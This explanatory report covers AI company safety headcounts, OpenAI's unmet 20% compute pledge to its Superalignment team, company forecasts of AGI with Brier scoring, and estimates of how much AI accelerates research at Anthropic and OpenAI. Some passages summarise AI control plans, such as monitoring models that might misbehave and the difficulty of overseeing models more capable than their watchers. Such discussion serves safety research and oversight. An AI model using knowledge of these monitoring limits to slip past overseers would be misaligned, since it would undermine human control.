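In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published a rough estimate of the number of safety staff at AI companies (Olson 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*). According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. The summary puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three.

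The 3.4% is a share of all employees, including those in sales and administration, so the share of researchers who work on safety could be much higher. Mentat also points out that the estimate does not define a safety role. The term could cover jobs as different as alignment research (trying to make models act as their developers intend), testing models for weaknesses, content moderation and policy work.

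A company can greatly change the share of its researchers it reports as working on safety by changing its definition of safety work, without moving anyone to a different job. Suppose 80 of a company's 1,000 researchers do only alignment work, and another 150 do work that makes models safer and also improves products. The company can truthfully report a share of 8% if it counts only the first group, 15.5% if it adds half of the second group's time, or 23% if it counts both groups in full.

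In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers they prefer. Researchers developed it as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful. Delaney and colleagues accept that there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. Human feedback was their largest category, and excluding it would reduce their count from 80 papers to 49. A company that reports a safety share should therefore give both the narrow and the broad figure, and keep its definitions the same from year to year.

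Outsiders can estimate the number of safety staff from staff profiles, job advertisements and the author lists of papers. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, warns that advertisements show the roles a company wants to fill rather than its current staff. A team with 20 vacancies might be large and growing, or new.

Departures are easier to see because the people leaving often announce them. Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who left OpenAI after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the leaders of a prominent safety team, resigned that May. A list of departures shows that a company has lost experience, but not whether it has hired replacements.

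### Spending

Outsiders know even less about safety budgets, though they can make a crude estimate for OpenAI. Assuming a round $1 million a year for each of its roughly 200 safety staff, the staff would cost $200 million. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026. If safety teams received 1% of that, their share would be $500 million, and at 20% it would be $10 billion. The estimate therefore depends much more on the safety teams' share of computing power than on their salaries.

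### Computing power and the 20% pledge

Researchers need large numbers of specialised chips to experiment on big models, so a safety team with little computing power can't try its more ambitious ideas. In July 2023 OpenAI made a public promise about this. It announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Over a four-year period, the company promised, this work would receive "20% of the compute we've secured to date". (Compute means computing power.)

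Ten months later Sutskever and Leike, who led the team, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received anything close to the promised amount. They said the team got its compute through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and that executives routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's sources agreed that there were shortages but disagreed about when they began. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

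In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that the team had received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to four people who had worked on it or closely with it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #16*). One researcher said most of that compute was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she replied that the commitment had never been realistic. The team believed OpenAI reserved better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes.

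The wording of the pledge made it very hard to check. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. The company might have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The pledge also covered only compute "secured to date", so the amount stayed fixed while the company kept growing. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023, it would owe the team 20 in total, or five a year if it spread them evenly. If its compute then tripled, five units would be less than 2% of its total.

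On the most lenient reading, the New Yorker's figures alone do not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. That defence is weak because the company disbanded the team in the first year, so it could no longer give the team a larger share in the fourth. Murati's reported reply also suggests that nobody was planning to increase its share.

OpenAI later described the pledge more broadly. Five senators asked in a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024) whether the company still planned to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. OpenAI said it would, allocating the 20% to "safety-related research over multiple years", in the words of BNN Bloomberg (2024). That could include testing and safeguards for current products, which were not Superalignment's job. ConductAtlas, a site that annotates company policies, notes that OpenAI's safety standards state the 20%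 commitment without defining how to measure compute, what period the commitment covers or how anyone verifies it.

Outsiders can now estimate a company's total compute fairly well. Epoch AI, for example, calculates that OpenAI was using around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. To work out the share a company spends on safety research, outsiders would also need a definition of safety research and records of how the company used its chips.

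No frontier developer appears to have made a comparable numerical pledge in 2026, but outside researchers have suggested how one might work. According to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a minimum share of compute for transparent safety research. Gan, an economist, modeled a company that divides its compute between safety research, capability research and customers. In the model, committing to a fixed safety share before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside, unless the safety research also advances capabilities. If it does, the definition of safety research affects how risky the pledge is as well as how generous it looks.

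*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how a company could produce figures that others can check. The company would keep a database of everything its chips do, recording the type of work, the model, the user and the number of chip-hours. It would then weight the chip-hours by type of chip, separate capability research from everything else, and publish the totals. The weights would matter in a case like Superalignment's, because an hour on an old chip provides much less computing power than an hour on a new one. In one invented example, capability research takes 66% of a company's compute, and in another, where the company has agreed to slow down, it takes 20%.

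Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version could verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing could reduce the error to as little as about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, an auditor could easily distinguish a company that used 20% of its compute for safety from one that used 2%, but not a company that used 5% from one that used none.

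### Plans for controlling highly capable AI

Companies have published more about how they hope to control very capable AI than about the resources they devote to that work. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades companies on safety, searched eight companies for an explicit strategy for keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person in most areas, aligned or under control. It found research plans at three of them but no such strategy at any.

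Google DeepMind's safety plan is the most detailed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from April 2025, proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The company would train the model to behave well, and use monitoring and security measures to limit the damage if that training failed. Before deploying a model, it would make a structured argument either that the model could not cause severe harm or that safeguards would catch any misbehaviour.

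As models improve, the company will no longer be able to argue that they lack the ability to do harm, and will have to rely on catching them if they try. That becomes harder if the models are more capable than the people and systems watching them. The plan defines AGI as AI at about the level of the top 1% of skilled adults, so it addresses a less extreme problem than the one OpenAI gave to Superalignment.

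Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, from 2023, describes three scenarios, in which alignment is easy, moderately hard or close to impossible, and lists six areas of research. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has since set a goal for one of these areas, interpretability. He wants tools that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Outsiders would need to know what counts as a problem, and how many the tools had missed, to judge whether Anthropic had met this goal. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, has proposed a more practical approach that uses continuous testing and overlapping safeguards and does not depend on any one method working.

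When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, it admitted that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligent AI. After the team's leaders left, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, favoured rigorous testing of models in development over theoretical work on future ones. OpenAI has since published general principles, such as using several layers of defence and keeping humans in control, and committed to keeping its models' written reasoning as easy to monitor as possible. The New Yorker's reporters asked to interview its researchers on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or permanent loss of control. A company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing," according to Tech Brew. One representative's remark does not prove that OpenAI has no such researchers, but it is strange given that the company once promised them a fifth of its compute.

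The institute found much less at the other companies. Meta and xAI had begun to engage with the subject, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it was working on a strategy. DeepSeek and Alibaba had published nothing on the subject. None of the eight companies had published a numerical limit on the risk of losing control. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report does not give one either, because it rates that risk in words.

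Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development in September 2026 and said they would put safety ahead of growth. Amodei wants to spend the extra time on safety research, according to Gan. But Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the companies' proposals depend on cooperation between rivals and, to some extent, on government regulation. If the companies do slow down, figures on how they divide their compute would show whether the extra time is going to safety research.

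## Company forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

How much safety research is enough depends partly on how long researchers have before advanced AI arrives. AI companies have often said when they think AI will match or exceed human experts, but some of these statements commit them to much more than others. An executive can give one estimate in an interview and a different one the next month. A company that announces a dated goal is promising to try, but may privately expect to fail. Companies have to choose their words more carefully when they write to a government, though they are usually also asking for something. Researchers mention dates in papers mainly to explain why they chose one method over another.

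Companies also give shorter-term warnings that a particular model may be about to cross a danger threshold. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company found preliminary evidence on August 7, 2026 that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities, as defined in its safety framework. It restricted Astra to more secure research systems. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by early September OpenAI was releasing Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for cybersecurity. Outsiders can judge a warning like this fairly easily, because the company has already defined the threshold and the wait to see whether the model crosses it is short.

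Other warnings are vaguer. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that biological risks "may soon follow" those already visible in cybersecurity. That wording gives governments no threshold or date to plan around. European rules now call for timeline estimates from developers.

### The latest statement from each company

In its latest statement, a September announcement with no named author, OpenAI reported "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expressed more worry in an essay published under his own name the same day.

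Google DeepMind's latest forecast came from its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). Anthropic's latest estimate is in Amodei's June essay, where he thought powerful AI was likely to arrive if scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve predictably with more computing power, held for "only a year or two longer". The company has since said in its stock market prospectus that it expects future models to speed up its research considerably.

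ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) quotes Elon Musk as saying in March that humans were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as xAI improved its Grok models. His remark describes a trend but includes no date. Meta and Microsoft do not appear to have published a dated company forecast.

### Anthropic's submission to the White House

In March 2025 Anthropic (2025) responded to a White House request for advice on AI policy. It wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and listed four things such a system could do:

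- match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines
- use every interface available to a person working at a computer
- reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks
- control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

On its website, Anthropic summarised the same submission more boldly, writing "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The wording sent to officials, "could emerge as soon as", gives an early date that the company thinks possible, and someone who put the chance at 10% could honestly write it. "We expect" suggests a chance of more than 50%. The website also left out most of 2027, which the submission's window had included.

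In September 2025 Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, stood by the forecast, writing that powerful AI was on track to be "buildable end of 2026, running many copies 2027", though he said there were many reasons it might not happen. Mowshowitz quoted this in *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress* and was surprised that Clark had not become more cautious after earlier predictions by Amodei fell short. Amodei had expected AI to write 90% of code by sometime between June and September 2025, and essentially all of it by about March 2026. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was writing "most of the code" at major AI companies, so AI's share of coding had grown as he predicted, but more slowly.

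Amodei's "year or two longer" means mid-2027 to mid-2028 if counted from June 2026. That is later than the window given on the website and overlaps with the one in the submission.

As of December 2026, it is too early to say whether the forecast was right. AI has come closest to meeting the definition in mathematics, where AI systems have proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Autonomy looks further off. In September, Anthropic said that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development under human supervision, but ABC News noted that the company had not said how close it was to a model that could improve itself without people.

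### Google DeepMind's planning assumption

Google DeepMind researchers made a weaker claim in April 2025 in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). They were "highly uncertain" about when powerful AI would arrive, but found it "plausible" that it would arrive by 2030. Their plan covers AI at about the level of the top 1% of skilled adults. "Plausible" could mean a 10% chance or a 60% chance, and the claim would not be disproved if 2030 passed without such a system.

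The paper is more useful for showing how the estimate shaped Shah and colleagues' safety plan. Because there might be little time, they wanted safety measures that the company could put in place quickly when needed, so they concentrated on ones that fit the way it already trains models. Some other approaches offered stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time. They also thought that AI might speed up AI research enough to start a runaway feedback loop, which would leave people very little time to notice problems, so their plan allows for AI to take over more of the safety work. A company confident that AGI would not arrive before 2045 would have had good reason to choose differently.

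The far end of Hassabis's forecast for AGI moved from roughly 2035 to late 2029 in about a year. In late 2025 he said that AGI was five to ten years away, or roughly 2030 to 2035, and would need one or two more major breakthroughs. TelecomLive's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis says AGI is still 5–10 years away* also reports that he had earlier given a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, a rare case of an executive stating a probability. In June 2026 his estimate was "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year", according to Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO*. His October estimate of two to three years puts AGI between late 2028 and late 2029.

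Kanchwala notes that news outlets disagree about some of the figures in between, partly because Hassabis usually counts from the day of the interview. A forecast of "three to five years" made in January and repeated in the same words in December puts the arrival date almost a year later.

### OpenAI's research intern and AI researcher

Sam Altman announced two OpenAI goals in a late October 2025 post, which Kellogg (2025) reproduces in *Bluesky Thread*. The company wanted an automated AI research intern by September 2026, "running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs" (the chips that do most AI computing), and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. "We may totally fail at this goal," Altman wrote, but OpenAI thought disclosing it was in the public interest because the possible effects were so large.

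The Information called the same dates a "very specific prediction" when Pachocki gave them, but Altman called them a "goal". The difference matters because, if OpenAI privately gave itself a 30% chance of building the intern on time, it could miss the date without having made a wrong prediction.

Altman did not define "intern" in his post. In March 2026, six months before the deadline, Pachocki defined it as a system to which a researcher could delegate tasks "that would take a person a few days", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. On September 6, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached the goal. It defined an intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks" while people direct the work, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI therefore had not lowered the standard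 for task length since March. It did not give the number of GPUs, which had been the most measurable part of Altman's post.

Most of the evidence was about how much researchers used the agents. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

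OpenAI also tried to measure how often agents succeeded at what researchers asked them to do, which is closer to the definition. It used an AI system to classify the outcomes, left out the uncertain ones, and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. Those tasks would take a person a day at most, while the goal was about tasks of a few days. In its written account, OpenAI does not give a success rate for the longer tasks or the rate that would have counted as missing the goal.

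Outsiders could confirm that Altman had set the date in advance, compare the definitions, and try OpenAI's public models on research tasks of their own. They could not repeat the measurement, because they had no access to the tasks that OpenAI's researchers had set or to the classifier's outputs. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that the same company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. The article suggests watching whether better models arrive faster than before. Anyone can do that, but more chips would also produce better models sooner.

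OpenAI's claim is believable, partly because the company chose to disclose the awkward figure about interventions. But "can carry out" is a very low standard, since an agent that finished one multi-day task in five might meet it.

OpenAI still has time to set a clearer test for the automated researcher. In March 2026 it planned a system of many agents that could work independently on hard problems in mathematics, physics, biology and politics, with people setting the goals. In September it was aiming for an AI researcher that could advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision. Kahn describes a system that could also choose its own research questions. A system could easily fit one of these descriptions and not the others, so in March 2028 OpenAI would be free to pick whichever one its system fits.

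### What makes a forecast usable

Readers can learn from a forecast if they know how confident the forecaster was and can later tell whether it came true. That requires a defined capability, a date, a probability and a rule for deciding the outcome.

Forecasts of AGI are hard to compare because companies define the term differently. In September 2026, OpenAI's leaders spoke openly of AGI's arrival, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. The next month, Google DeepMind's Hassabis said that AGI was still two to three years away. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed a test that involves training a system only on knowledge from before 1911 to see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The two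 companies may agree about what today's models can do and disagree only about what counts as AGI.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tried to turn Anthropic's statement into something testable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from November 2025. Greenblatt knew of no other company with an official timeline and thought that Anthropic deserved some credit for having one. By Greenblatt's reading, powerful AI could do virtually all of the work of AI research, of remote scientific research at most companies, and of most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. AI research is probably the easiest of these to judge, so the version below uses only that:

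| Element | Anthropic in March 2025 | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, with three other abilities | Can advance AI without human help, at least as fast as human researchers would |
| Date | "Late 2026 or early 2027" | By July 1, 2027 |
| Probability | "We expect" | 50% |
| Deciding the outcome | Not stated | An investigator with access to the leading companies' internal records publishes a verdict by October 1, 2027, and "unclear" counts as no |

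Anthropic's statements ranged from "expect" to "could", so the 50% is Greenblatt's guess at what the company meant. Greenblatt did not name a judge, but it would have to be somebody outside the companies. Employees would know fairly quickly if AI had taken over their research, but the public might not find out for months if the company kept the system to itself.

Greenblatt gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true, mainly because AI would have to improve much faster than existing trends. Greenblatt also worked backwards from March 2027 to estimate what Anthropic should expect along the way if the forecast were right. By June 2026, AI would usually succeed at engineering tasks that take an employee two weeks, and by September it would make research engineers about five times as productive. In OpenAI's figures for the summer, people stepped in during most successful tasks of four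 to eight hours, which suggests that its agents were not that far along. But Greenblatt made the 6% estimate before the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026, and someone making it today might choose a higher number.

### Scoring a forecast

Once a forecast has a probability and a clear outcome, anyone can score it. The usual method is the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the probability and what happened:

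$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Here *p* is the probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one company gives a 70% chance of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and another gives 30%. If nobody builds one by then, the first company scores 0.7², or 0.49, and the second scores 0.3², or 0.09. The table also includes the 50% and 6% from Anthropic's forecast:

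| Probability given | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 6% | 0.88 | 0.004 |

Forecasters do best under this method by giving the probability they really believe. If a company believes the probability is *q* but announces *p*, the score it should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The company can't change the second term on the right, and the first is zero only when the company announces the probability it believes. A company that believed 30% would expect to score 0.37 if it announced 70% to impress investors, and 0.21 if it announced 30%.

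One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. A fair judgement would need dozens of forecasts, most of them about the next few months. In Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt also wanted Anthropic to predict what AI would be able to do at points before 2027, so that people could find out early whether the company was right and change their plans.

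### How far to trust the companies

AI companies have good reasons to sound close to a breakthrough. OpenAI announced its research goals alongside a plan to spend $1.4 trillion on computing power, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Investors would be much less keen on that plan if they thought advanced AI was thirty years away. Short timelines probably also help with recruitment, because ambitious researchers like to be where important work is about to happen.

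Forecasts are also useful in lobbying. In the submission that contained its forecast, Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chip exports, 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, and AI assistance wherever federal employees handle text, images, audio or video. Chip controls would hold back Chinese competitors, and wider federal use of AI would mean more sales for companies like Anthropic. Other requests were less clearly in its commercial interest. Anthropic also wanted the government to test powerful models, and thought that developers should have to test their own if there was evidence of critical risks to national security.

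Amodei (2024) acknowledged in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI companies can "come off like propagandists" when they dwell on the benefits of AI. Amodei also disliked "talking your book", investors' slang for promoting your own investments.

Companies' forecasts have erred in both directions, though, whereas mere advertising should be consistently too optimistic. Amodei's prediction about code was too optimistic, but an OpenAI forecast from November 2025 was far too modest. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. In September 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics.

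Short timelines also do not always lead executives to the policy that would suit their companies best. Amodei argues that the government should be able to block unsafe models, and told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), that the speed of progress was a warning sign and a reason to slow down. Hassabis expects AGI nearly as soon but thinks "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Public statements may not match what a company does in private. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote on X that tech companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory audits.

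Another way to test a company's sincerity is to compare its public forecasts with its revenue projections. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030* pointed out that Anthropic expected revenue of $34.5 billion in 2027, while Microsoft's was already about $250 billion a year. That seemed oddly little for a company about to have what Anthropic calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The argument now looks weak, because by early May 2026 Anthropic was reportedly approaching $45 billion in annualised revenue, according to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*. Annualised revenue scales up a short recent period to a full year, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the projection was clearly a poor guide to how fast the company would grow.

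The best reason to listen to the companies is that they have seen models nobody else has. The model behind the Millennium Prize proof was more powerful than Astra, which OpenAI had released only days before announcing the result, so people outside OpenAI who forecast from public models that week were using out-of-date information. The companies also have internal measurements of how much AI is speeding up their research.

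Companies also act on their forecasts and spend heavily on them. Google DeepMind chose its safety methods partly because AGI might arrive by 2030, and OpenAI is planning data centres on a scale that makes sense only if AI keeps improving. These actions are decent evidence that the companies believe their forecasts but weaker evidence that the forecasts are right, and a company that has already committed the money has a new reason to keep believing. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced a decision to leave in September 2026 because Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Someone who gives up a job over a forecast has less to gain from exaggerating it than someone who is using it to raise money.

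A forecast also deserves less weight the further ahead it reaches. When OpenAI warned in August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it could already test the model, and it gave Astra that rating within a month. Its private data are much less useful for predicting whether it will have the system it hopes for by March 2028, because that system does not exist yet.

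## Company measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

If AI is speeding up AI research, a forecast that extrapolates from past progress will predict advances too late, and the error can be large. Anthropic's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of software tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours. Reaching tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours, requires a little under four more doublings, which would take 26 months at the old pace and 15 at the new one.

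The trend alone can't show that AI caused the change, because more chips or better human ideas would also make models improve faster. To separate these causes, people need to know what AI does inside the companies and how much sooner the work gets finished because of it. Anthropic and OpenAI published such figures in 2026, and Anthropic also let METR examine its internal data.

### Eight times as much code

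Anthropic's most quoted figure is that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, up from a few percent before February 2025. Elsewhere in the article that gives the eightfold figure, Anthropic compares the new rate with 2021 to 2025. The 2024 baseline makes more sense, because output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and was already climbing in 2025.

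The company says that eight is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since it counts lines of code and not their quality. Researchers also do many things besides coding. If coding takes up a share *c* of their time and becomes *g* times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-c) + c/g}$$

Suppose coding is 60% of the work and becomes eight times faster. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 40 hours of other work and 7.5 hours of coding, so the researcher finishes about 2.1 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, the researcher would finish only 2.5 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it because its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

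This calculation counts the eightfold increase as a gain in speed, but Anthropic measured how much code its staff produced. A researcher who does the same mix of work 2.1 times as fast will produce 2.1 times as much code, not eight times as much. Anthropic's staff must therefore be writing much more code for each thing they accomplish. Some of it could be for extra experiments that nobody had time for before, and some of it could be padding.

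Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, tried to work out what eight times the code implies for research. Kwa used a standard economic model in which researchers can shift their time towards whatever AI makes cheaper. In its simplest form, research output grows by

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

where *M* is the growth in code and *β* is the share of time that researchers used to spend on coding. Kwa assumed a share of 50%, which gives the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

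One might expect the answer to depend heavily on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking of ideas or interpreting results. It hardly does, because the observed eightfold growth rules out the extreme combinations:

| How well code substitutes for other work | Implied speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
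| Poorly | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Well | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The gain is similar whether code is a good or a poor substitute for other research work, but the share of time researchers spend coding is very different. They spend most of the day producing code if it is a good substitute, and otherwise write it extremely quickly and spend the time they save on other things. Anthropic could measure this share fairly easily, and Chan and colleagues had already asked companies to track how their researchers divide their time.

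The bigger uncertainty is whether a line of code is as useful as it used to be. In an early 2025 METR experiment, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a given task when they could use AI. Kwa took a middle value of 1.83, which reduces the eightfold growth to about 4.4-fold and the gain in research output to roughly twofold. But Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the growth, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the baseline, and output then rose to 5.8 times in early 2026 and later to eight times. Another problem is that some of the code is nice to have but barely useful. For example, Kwa's colleagues have built web interfaces and project diagrams that they would never have bothered to write by hand.

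Kwa's best guess is that AI coding tools made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive. In April, however, Anthropic had said that AI was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress. These estimates are compatible, because progress depends on computing power as well as people. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested this rough rule:

$$\text{progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}$$

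Under that rule, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes progress only 1.8 times as fast if computing power stays the same. Doubling the pace would require making them about 3.5 times as productive.

Anthropic's safety framework sets its threshold at AI doubling the pace of progress, so progress from extra chips does not count. Kwa gives an example in which researchers become 3.5 times as productive while computing power grows eightfold in two years. Progress would then be about five times as fast by the time AI's contribution reached the threshold. A government trying to work out how long it has to prepare would care about this total speedup.

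### Asking the staff, and testing the model

Anthropic also surveyed its research teams in March 2026. The 130 respondents compared how much they produced with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, with how much they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Such estimates may be unreliable, because people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. However, they were less used to the tools than Anthropic's staff are, and the tools were much worse.

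The speed-up is also hard to define. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) distinguished between how much faster AI made people and how much more value it helped them create. If a researcher gets AI to build an interactive dashboard in ten minutes that would have taken two days by hand, the speed-up is enormous, but the researcher might never have thought the dashboard worth two days. Similarly, in April, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do it. The fixes were clearly useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because nobody was going to spend that long on them.

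Anthropic used an earlier staff survey as part of the argument in its February risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of the research itself.

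Tests of the model avoid some of these problems. With each new release, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against taking the 52 literally, because the figure depends on how inefficient the original code was. The comparison between models is more informative. It shows very fast improvement at a task where someone else has set the goal and a computer can check the answer.

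A model's ability to choose what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic's staff found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path. They showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whose idea was better. Mythos Preview beat the researcher 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model the previous November. This selection of cases favored the models, because the researcher had chosen badly in all of them. In a footnote, Anthropic reports that when it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

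The most impressive result came from a whole project, in which Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Problems with a clear score suit AI agents unusually well, so the result is probably weak evidence about research where nobody yet knows what a good answer would look like.

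### How much of the work AI does

OpenAI's September account, *Research acceleration*, focuses on how much its researchers use AI agents. It reports 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. As recently as May, agents across the research organisation were working fewer total hours than people. By mid-August, the median researcher by usage was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth were each using more than $7,000 a day.

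These numbers measure effort. An agent that spends six hours making no progress adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours finding a bug, and a researcher can start four agents on the same problem and keep only the best answer. OpenAI also defines "researcher" broadly enough to include managers and people who build infrastructure. It reported that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown greatly, so a record would have been likely even without AI's help.

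OpenAI's breakdown of what the agents do is more useful. It sorts their output using a list of research tasks drawn up by Epoch AI, which runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing, to communicating the results. Every category grew between January and August. In January most of the output was code. By August there was much more technical help and monitoring of training runs, but very little high-level planning. This suggests people were still choosing the direction, although planning takes fewer words than coding, so it would be a small share of the output whoever did it.

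OpenAI's best statistic may be the falling number of requests for technical help that researchers post in an internal channel. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel staffed by people. Some teams that held office hours for researchers with failing experiments also saw attendance drop, and one stopped holding them. This evidence doesn't rely on researchers estimating their own productivity, and they would be unlikely to stop asking colleagues for help if the agents kept giving them bad answers. However, it covers only one kind of obstacle, and OpenAI does not expect the overall pace of progress to match any of these figures.

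Later in September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that each company track how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. Anthropic published its own current figures for these measures and reported that Claude led 26% of model research and development.

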